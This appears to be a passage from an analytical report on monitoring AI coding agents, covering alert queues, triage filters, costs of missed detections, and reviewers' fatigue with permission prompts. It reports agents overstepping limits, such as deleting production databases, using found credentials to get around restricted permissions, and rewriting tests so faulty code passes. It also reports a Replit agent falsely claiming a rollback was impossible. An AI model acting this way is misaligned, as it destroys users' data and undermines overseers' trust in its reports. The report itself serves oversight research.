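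Anthropic has also begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agree to receive them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had not decided on the other 9. Sending unchecked reports moves the work of checking to the maintainers, who may have less time for it than the security firms do.

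### When alerts arrive faster than people clear them

Reviewers have limited hours, so time spent on one alert delays the others. The formula for a finding's value omits this delay because it treats each alert separately, as if a reviewer were always free to look at it.

The monitor that judges 50,000 actions a day raises about 200 false alarms daily. A reviewer who needs 10 minutes per alert can clear 40 a day. Without help, the backlog grows by 160 a day and reaches 800 after five working days. A new alert then has to wait another 20 working days. By the time it is reviewed, the agent has either finished its task or been idle for about a month, waiting for the reviewer.

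Waiting times become long even before the reviewer falls behind. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, standard queueing theory gives the average time from alert to decision as

1 ÷ (c − a)

where c is the number of alerts the reviewer can clear in an hour and a is the number that arrive. For a reviewer who can clear six an hour, the results are:

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
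| -: | -: | -: |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 7 | 100% | Grows without limit |

When agents stop until a reviewer answers, a team that keeps its reviewers busy all day makes its agents wait for hours. The reviewers need a good deal of spare time to answer promptly.

Glasswing's backlog of unreviewed candidate flaws grew from roughly 23,000 to 31,600 in less than four weeks, though some of those candidates went straight to maintainers. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates in early October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November there were 37,966 candidates, and people had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic describes human capacity as the bottleneck.

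Repairs lagged behind too. Between early September and early November, VulnCheck counted 11,813 new findings and only 15 more marked as fixed. The 15 is probably too low, given the gap between the ledger and the dashboard, but even Anthropic's total of 629 patches is less than 2% of its 37,966 findings.

Hiring enough people to review every alert is rarely an option. SANS, a security training organisation, calculates that spending 10 minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. Most teams leave some alerts unread, which lowers the recall of the whole system. If a monitor catches 83% of harmful actions but reviewers look at only 37% of its alerts, chosen at random, they see 31% of the harmful actions. Sorting the alerts by risk helps only if the risk scores are good at separating real harms from false alarms.

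### Putting a model between the monitor and the person

Another way to clear the queue is to have a language model investigate each alert first and pass on only those that seem real. In the Tencent study, the models took between 2 and 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents per warning. But the model may discard correct alerts along with the false ones.

Du and colleagues tested several methods on 433 warnings that Tencent's staff had already checked, of which 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis to work out whether the program could ever follow the path that leads to the fault. Its results depended on the language model:

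| Language model | False warnings removed | Real bugs lost |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% (about 308) | 12% (about 13) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% (about 312) | 14% (about 15) |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% (about 321) | 21% (about 22) |
| GPT-4o | 98% (about 321) | 25% (about 26) |

With Claude Opus 4, the filter would save about 105 hours of checking, at 20 minutes for each false warning and 10 for each real bug it discards. It would discard 13 real bugs, so it would save about 8 hours for each bug lost. The filter is therefore worthwhile only if missing a bug does less harm, on average, than losing 8 hours of work. GPT-4o removes the most false warnings, about 13 more than Claude Opus 4, but it also loses about 13 more bugs. Using it instead makes sense only if missing a bug does less harm than losing half an hour of work.

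Such a filter loses at least one real bug in nine, so Du and colleagues are too generous when they suggest it could replace at least one round of human review "without compromising reliability". All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may lose fewer bugs. The method also matters, because simply asking the same models whether each warning was real removed only 26–52% of the false warnings and lost 16–38% of the bugs.

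When a filter screens a monitor's alerts, the fractions of harmful actions that each stage keeps multiply. If a monitor catches 83% of harmful actions and a filter keeps 88% of the correct alerts, only 73% of harmful actions reach a person. A report on a filter is therefore of little use unless it counts the real findings that the filter discarded. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), for instance, reports cutting false positives from 225 to 20 and triage time by 91%, but a filter that deleted every warning would do better on both measures.

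Filters for security alerts can lose far more. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, including 225 caused by the attack. Agents built in five common ways dismissed between 40% and 70% of those 225. They often searched for related activity, found nothing and took the empty result as proof that the alert was harmless. Asking an agent to review its own decision made matters worse. In one design, this corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

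Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. This system dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person.

The test was easier than it sounds, however, because two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The result is good evidence that the new design beats the other five on the same alerts, but weak evidence that it would lose only 3% elsewhere. It also supports making dismissal harder than escalation, because a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

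A model can also help without dismissing any alerts. *SherAgent* (2026) traces each alert back to the event that started it and writes a report for the analyst. It has processed 53,849 alerts in a working security operations centre, and analysts who checked 980 of its investigations judged more than 96% of them successful. In tests, an investigation took about three minutes and cost 10 cents. Five of the ten analysts surveyed said it saved them more than 10 minutes per alert.

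This approach still sends every alert to a person, so it can't discard one itself, but a misleading report could persuade the analyst to dismiss a real attack. It shortens each review without reducing the number of alerts. If good reports cut a 10-minute check to 3 minutes, the reviewer in the earlier example could clear about 130 alerts a day instead of 40, which is still fewer than the 200 that arrive.

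## What a missed detection costs

A missed harmful action may be repairable in a minute, or it may destroy a company's whole database, and the command often doesn't show which. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on live production systems. Both were temporary tables that a developer had just created and meant to rebuild. A review found that the deletions were authorised, and the company lost nothing. The same command with another table's name might have destroyed customer records.

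### What sets the cost

The seriousness of a missed detection depends on how severe the damage is, whether it can be reversed, how far it spreads, how soon someone notices, and whether another safeguard remains in place. An unwanted edit under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, usually does little harm because it affects one project, shows up in a list of changes, and takes one command to undo. Deleting a production database affects all its users immediately, and only a copy stored elsewhere can restore the data.

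The harm from a missed detection can depend more on whether the damage can be undone than on what the agent did. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models routine tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. On Cassandra, the agents destroyed or altered protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, but automatic snapshots restored the rows every time. On MySQL they did so in 66 of 432 trials, and every loss was permanent. The test somewhat exaggerates this contrast, because the researchers had cleared a change log that MySQL keeps by default and that might have helped recover the rows.

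*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found damage outside the project folder in 42% of them. Where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered, the damage was easy to undo in 31% of cases, took substantial effort to undo in 29% and involved some permanent loss in 40%.

These shares probably overstate the harm from an ordinary miss, since people rarely post about a file they restored in a minute. The same is probably true of *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which rates nearly 60% of 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. The figures from Zhong and colleagues also combine 158 confirmed losses with 49 attacks that were only demonstrated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) labels the two separately in its 487 records, which makes it a better starting point for estimating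 harm.

Most users in the file reports noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later, and in 8% of cases the victim never found out, typically because the agent had silently leaked a credential. Late detection can make a recoverable loss permanent. ClickHouse, another database Kaya and colleagues tested, lets users restore a deleted table for only eight minutes by default.

An agent's own account of what happened is unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, according to Kaya and colleagues, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

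### Three incidents from 2026

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file, which he had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform began creating duplicates of existing infrastructure. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old state file across. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and ran `terraform destroy`.

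The command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He had upgraded his support plan to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

A monitor could have seen the agent replace the state file and then issue a command to delete everything listed in the new one. The word "destroy" alone wouldn't have shown that the command was a mistake, because Grigorev did want some things deleted. He read the agent's reason for the command, found it logical and let it run. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have had to compare the list with the duplicates he had asked the agent to remove.

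Two months later, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on that volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

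Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), written for Railway, reports that the company later recovered all of it. The incident therefore caused well over a day of disruption but no permanent loss of the three months of bookings.

A monitor could have detected at least two warning signs. The agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task, and its request contained the word `volumeDelete`. The request identified the volume only by a code, so a monitor probably couldn't have told that the volume held production data. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, which was reason enough to block the request.

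In the third case, the security company CybelAngel found 880 files of a consultant's notes in a public GitHub repository on 28 March 2026. CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub* (2026) attributes the upload to an AI tool. The notes were public for about 48 hours, and CybelAngel, which sells this kind of detection, sent formal reports to six clients whose sensitive data it had found there. Closing the repository can't retrieve any copies already made. A monitor could have detected that the destination was public, and Anthropic's monitor now checks this before an agent pushes code.

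### When something else catches the miss

The argument for favouring precision, drawn from static analysis, assumes that somebody catches what the tool misses later on, or that the miss costs little. We can test this by estimating the average cost of a miss:

average cost = chance that no later check stops the harm × (loss that nobody can recover + cost of recovery)

Suppose a monitor misses a bug that would take 10 hours to repair after release, and tests and code review catch 80% of such bugs before then. The miss adds about 2 hours of work on average, ignoring the smaller amount of time needed to fix bugs caught before release. Now suppose the monitor misses an agent deleting a database that would take 2,000 hours to rebuild. Later checks can't prevent the deletion. If a backup restores 95% of the data after 20 hours of work, recovery takes 120 hours, including 100 to rebuild the rest.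 If the agent deletes the backup too, recovery takes the full 2,000 hours.

The premise therefore holds for some actions and not others:

| Action | What can still limit the loss | Does the premise hold? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Editing code that version control tracks | Tests, review and earlier versions | Usually |
| Deleting a volume on a service that delays deletion | An undo period, now 48 hours at Railway | If somebody notices in time |
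| Overwriting work that nobody has saved to version control | A separate backup, if there is one | Often not |
| Deleting a production database | A backup the agent can't reach | Only in part |
| Publishing confidential files | Nothing that retrieves the copies | No |

The premise holds best for ordinary code edits, which is why Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip its classifier. But it can fail even there. Projects often exclude files that contain secrets from version control, so it can't restore them. The version history is stored in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of agents rewriting tests so that faulty code passed, which disables one of the checks the premise relies on. And an edit to a file that controls live jobs, like `jobs.json` in AmPermBench, can do damage before anyone reviews it.

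### What Anthropic found in flagged sessions

The best figures on serious misses in ordinary work come from Anthropic's review of Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, which it calls production-level, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. The rate was lower with automatic review at every severity level Anthropic tested.

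This comparison is useful because it counts serious harm directly, whereas an average miss rate treats a lost scratch file and a lost database alike. But it doesn't show that automatic review caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Those who approved actions by hand may have been working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. They may also have been more careful, which would make it look better.

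The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline tended to flag sessions in which the monitor had blocked something, the automatic group would contain many sessions where no harm occurred, which would make its share look low. The sessions also came only from opted-in accounts, and any blind spot in the model that graded them affects the result. Anthropic published no session counts, so readers can't work out how precise the percentages are. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

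### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can recognise a harmful action and still fail to prevent most of the damage. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that Claude Code had allegedly erased a developer's work at that speed. If the deletion ran at an even pace, a person who stopped it after 10 seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another, which can make a deletion look much smaller than it is.

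*StepShield*, the benchmark by Felicia and colleagues, measures whether alarms come in time. Each rogue run has a label for the step at which the agent first departs from its task. The detector judges one proposed step at a time, without seeing later ones, and only its first alarm counts. The early intervention rate is

rogue runs flagged at the first harmful step or within the next k steps ÷ all rogue runs flagged

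with k normally set to 3. An alarm before the first harmful step earns no credit, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that the detector flagged in time.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini | Text patterns |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Recall | 95% | 88% | 86% |
| Early intervention rate | 89% | 97% | 23% |
| Share of all rogue runs flagged in time | 85% | 85% | 20% |
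| False positive rate | 5.6% | 0.9% | 77.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini has higher recall than o4-mini, but its advantage disappears when late and premature alarms are excluded. An operator who chose GPT-4.1-mini on recall alone might accept six times as many false alarms for no gain in timely detection. The two models could still differ somewhat in timely detection, since the test had only 108 rogue runs.

The pattern matcher's first alarm came five steps before the harm on average, although Felicia and colleagues describe its 23% as late detection. If alarms had halted the agent, the matcher would have stopped many rogue runs by luck, along with more than three-quarters of the harmless ones.

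The three-step window is also too long for destructive actions. An alarm at the end of it counts as early even though the harmful step and the two after it have already run. In the PocketOS case, a single request deleted the database, so only an alarm on that request or earlier could have prevented the loss. On a larger set of 639 rogue runs, GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate was 59%, and it fell to 34% with a one-step window. The model's recall on that set was 62%, so it flagged about 37% of rogue runs within three steps. Felicia and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to unusually hard harmless runs in the larger one, but that can't explain why the model missed more rogue runs. AI models wrote the runs in both sets, so neither rate measures how quickly a detector would catch harm in real work.

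### Weighting recall by severity

The early intervention rate treats every rogue run as equally bad. To account for severity as well, we can measure how much of the total loss a monitor prevents:

severity-weighted recall = loss prevented ÷ loss if nothing had stopped the actions

A monitor prevents all of the loss from a harmful action if it raises an alarm before the action runs, and none if it misses the action. A late alarm prevents part of the loss, so it counts as a partial miss.

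Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions. Ninety would each take 1 hour to repair, nine would take 40 hours each, and one would delete a database that would take 2,000 hours to rebuild. The total possible repair time is 2,450 hours.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| :- | -: | -: |
| 1-hour harms caught | 88 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| 40-hour harms caught | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2,000-hour harm caught | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
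| Ordinary recall | 95% | 70% |
| Loss prevented | 368 hours | 2,420 hours |
| Severity-weighted recall | 15% | 99% |

Monitor A has much higher ordinary recall than monitor B, but it allows 2,082 hours of loss, compared with only 30 for monitor B. If monitor B stopped the largest deletion only halfway through, its weighted recall would fall to 58%, but its ordinary recall would still be 70%.

The weights should be estimates of loss, in hours or money, not grades on a scale like Anthropic's. Grades aren't proportional to loss, and an action graded 10 might cause a thousand times as much loss as one graded 7. Weighted recall is also very unstable when a few cases dominate it, since a single catch or miss can make a monitor look excellent or useless. A monitor that caught all five catastrophic actions in a test could still miss as many as 45% of such actions, at the 95% confidence level. It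 is therefore safer to report recall separately for each severity level, with the number of cases beside it.

### Reducing the damage instead of the misses

If one action can do more harm than all the others combined, even a monitor with 95% recall is a weak defence against it. Sandboxes, narrow permissions and backups may be a better use of effort, because they limit the damage whether or not the monitor flags the action. In principle, they also don't add to the alarms people have to review.

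The clearest evidence is for backups. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to run a library of typical mistakes on four database systems. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 applicable cases permanently destroyed protected rows, but none did with the minimum backup each vendor recommends. They made each backup before the mistake, with no ordinary work in between, so the test doesn't show how much recent data a real company would lose.

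A backup is little use if the agent can delete it too. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the backups visible to the customer disappeared with the database, and only copies held by the provider survived. In 215 of the 392 live-agent trials with permanent loss, the only thing lost was a backup table stored beside the original. Many of these agents had instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) describes the loss of months of work on a finished season that now can't air, which suggests that no usable copy survived.

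Narrow permissions work when the agent doesn't need the dangerous operation for its job. Kaya and colleagues gave agents accounts that could change data but not wipe whole collections. On the database Valkey, this reduced trials with permanent loss of original data from 48 of 432 to none. On PostgreSQL the number stayed at 21, because agents could still delete individual rows and often did the damage that way. When PostgreSQL blocked agents from removing a table to free disk space, some deleted its rows instead. No permission setting in the scripted tests prevented a cleanup meant for test data from running on production data, because the account could delete both.

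Agents can also get around narrow permissions by finding and using someone else's credentials. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents read an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table, then used it. The models were small, so stronger agents might do this more or less often. The PocketOS token caused the same problem outside the lab. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab admits that the company's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

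Sandboxes limit how far damage can spread, but an agent can still delete anything inside the sandbox that it has permission to change. According to Zhong and colleagues, sandboxes also often block legitimate work such as running tests, and many coding tools then ask the user to approve running the command outside the sandbox. Repeated requests lead some users to switch the sandbox off.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that avoids some of these problems by holding an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. But YoloFS can't undo a deletion on a remote server, and it needs the user's permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, because a read can't be undone.

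High recall is most valuable for actions that no backup can reverse, such as leaks and payments, and for commands that can damage the backups themselves. Anthropic's monitor, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This will sometimes block a legitimate transfer, but the user can still make it a minute later.

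## How the number of alerts changes the person who reviews them

When a monitor sends a doubtful action to a person, that person still has to recognise any harm. Experiments with alarms, most of them older than AI agents, suggest that people respond differently when alarms are frequent, when most of them are false, and when real trouble is rare. These findings cast doubt on an assumption used in most of the calculations so far, that a reviewer judges the hundredth alert as carefully as the first.

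### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after work Breznitz published in 1984. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

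This habit is harmful if true and false alarms look alike, because someone who answers a quarter of all alarms then answers only about a quarter of the true ones. In the earlier example, with one harmful action in 1,000, the monitor had a recall of 83% and a precision of 17%. Reviewers who behaved like the students and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones would stop only about 14% of harmful actions.

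Reviewers can usually investigate an alarm, though, and this makes a large difference. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers for faults while the participants also did other work. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues changed only how common faults were, which moved the alarms' precision between 10% and 90%. At a precision of 10%, the experiments gave these results:

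| Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Usual response at 10% precision |
| -: | :- | :- |
| 56 | No | Ignored most alarms, answering about 16% |
| 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost every alarm |
| 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 60 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms |

Ignoring alarms was a sensible choice in the first experiment. When nine alarms in ten are false and nobody can check them, a person who ignores them all is right 90% of the time. Misses and false alarms also carried equal penalties, which they would not in a real plant. When people could check the alarms, they did so even when the check nearly always showed that the alarm was false, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. But in the conditions where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about a fifth less of their other work than the people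 who couldn't check.

These results are encouraging for reviewers who have time and good information, but they may not extend to reviewing agents' actions. Checking an agent's command can take minutes instead of seconds. A monitor's precision can also fall well below 10% when harm is rare, a range Manzey and colleagues did not test.

Field evidence also shows that false alarms don't always lead people to neglect alerts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves rather than relying on the alerts.

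### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

A monitor affects people's behavior both when it raises an alert and when it doesn't. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert appears, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing when there is none. In Meyer's original account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A user who relies on an action monitor stops looking at the actions it doesn't flag.

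*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that made 32 mistakes in 80 trials. These mistakes were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

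| Alarm | Share of alarms that were true | Average response to a real failure |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 1.69 seconds |

The response times for the three groups with alarms cover only failures that set off the alarm. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took almost twice as long to respond as students with no alarm, probably because they checked the gauge again before answering. They also became less accurate at telling failures from normal readings. Misses didn't reduce compliance in this way, since students who knew that every alarm was true answered at once.

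False alarms also reduced reliance. Students in the false-alarm group could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, because it never missed a failure. But they steered worse than students with the perfect alarm, a sign that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and lose trust in the whole system.

This spillover is disputed. Manzey and colleagues found no obvious sign of it. The joystick experiment had only seven or eight students per group, and failures occurred in half of its trials, far more often than one would expect from a working agent.

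Misses reduce reliance only if people find out about them. In the second chemical plant experiment, when 98% of the containers that the system passed were good, participants almost never checked them. When 93% were good, they checked about 40% of them. The participants had practised with feedback and knew the system's error rates. A programmer whose monitor misses an unwanted change may not discover it for weeks, so they may keep relying on the absence of alerts for too long.

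### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even without alarms to annoy them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. When the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a hospital mixed 100 breast scans into its ordinary screening work over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the scans in the queue did. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found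 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

The laboratory session differed from the clinic in more ways than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they presumably had more reason to be careful because they believed the patients were real. The study was about scans, but someone reviewing alerts faces a similar task when almost every action in the queue is harmless.

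Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Like a monitor, a reviewer has a threshold for reporting harm, and a long run of harmless actions seems to raise it. The reviewer then raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm. The size of this shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results.

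Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter 1,420 times and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. If this is right, shorter shifts may help reviewers more than better instructions would.

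Few remedies for the low-prevalence effect have worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before they could answer didn't remove it, which suggests that permission prompts that make users pause before clicking may not help much either. The researchers had more success when they mixed 50 searches containing a planted target into 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards where the target had been. People then found more of the ordinary targets, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones. Airport scanners in many countries already insert images of fake weapons into travellers' bags. A team could likewise insert known harmful actions into its review queue, although reviewers who practised on deleted databases might get no better at noticing leaked credentials.

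### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic published the largest experiment on people who approve an agent's actions in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study, but nobody told them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous.

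The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that testers had approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked and rejected only 6 that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
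| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising detection from the classifier's 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or 5%. Those commands seem to have been harder for people as well, which makes human review a weaker second line of defence than its overall recall suggests.

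Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who are asked often start approving without reading. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so some of the drop may reflect who was still being tested rather than fatigue.

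Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, since they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. On these figures, a team would still miss most dangerous commands even if its reviewers were always fresh.

Programmers who work on their own projects might do better than the testers, who had no data of their own to lose and couldn't know which branch or database mattered to a colleague. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably favoured the classifier. On the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, where the right answer depended on who owned a job or a file, the classifier blocked only about 30% of the unauthorised actions it judged. An owner might recognise such a mistake immediately.

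Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor repeated a small set, the classifier's 1,053 verdicts provide less independent evidence than verdicts on 1,053 different commands would.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this study, so the 13.6% and 89% figures compare only their recall. The 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic gives for its classifier comes from a different set of actions. The experiment is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they click through many prompts, but weaker evidence about how much better the classifier is overall.

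### What users do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The rate alone doesn't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99% of the requested actions if fewer than 1 in 100 were harmful.

Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would catch 3% of dangerous commands. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about as often as real users reject prompts, the 17% of dangerous commands they caught early in a session was well above chance, but the 5% they caught after 50 prompts was barely above it.

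Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they don't approve everything an agent shows them. This doesn't mean they would catch more harm in a plan, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. Plans are also probably less frequent and easier to understand than permission prompts, and they concern the result the user wants, so designers can't tell which of these differences explains the higher rejection rate.

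Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, and their recall is zero for any action that never produces one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Gusto adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards that mode.

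### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as alerts accumulate, sending them more alerts could let more harm through. Turan explored this in a simulation using the same 125 agent actions that he had used to measure disagreement over labels. A model scored each action for risk. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. The chance that the reviewer caught a harmful action was

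r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to C, then loses 2 percentage points with each further review until only 20% remains. Turan tried every threshold for three capacities and looked for the one that let the fewest harmful actions through.

| Capacity (reviews) | Best share of actions to review | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through if all are reviewed |
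| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives all 125 actions, the first 25 get perfect attention, the next 40 get steadily less, and the last 60 get the minimum of 20%. At the best setting, the reviewer receives only 80 actions, and just 15 of them get the minimum. Some harmful actions then skip review, but the reviewer catches more of the others, which makes up for it.

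We can also work out when one more action is worth sending. Suppose a fresh reviewer faces a long queue in which each action has an average chance b of being harmful. Adding an action at the front pushes every other action back one place. The original queue then loses one perfect review and gains one at 20%, which costs 0.8b catches on average. The added action has its own chance q of being harmful, and the reviewer will catch it if it is. Sending it therefore increases the number of catches only if

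q > 0.8b

So an action that is much safer than the average one in the queue should not go to the reviewer, no matter how rare harm is overall. This also holds for reviewers who start out much worse than Turan's. If Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% purely because of fatigue, the minimum would be about 0.7b. A monitor can apply this rule only if its risk scores are good enough to identify which actions are safer than average.

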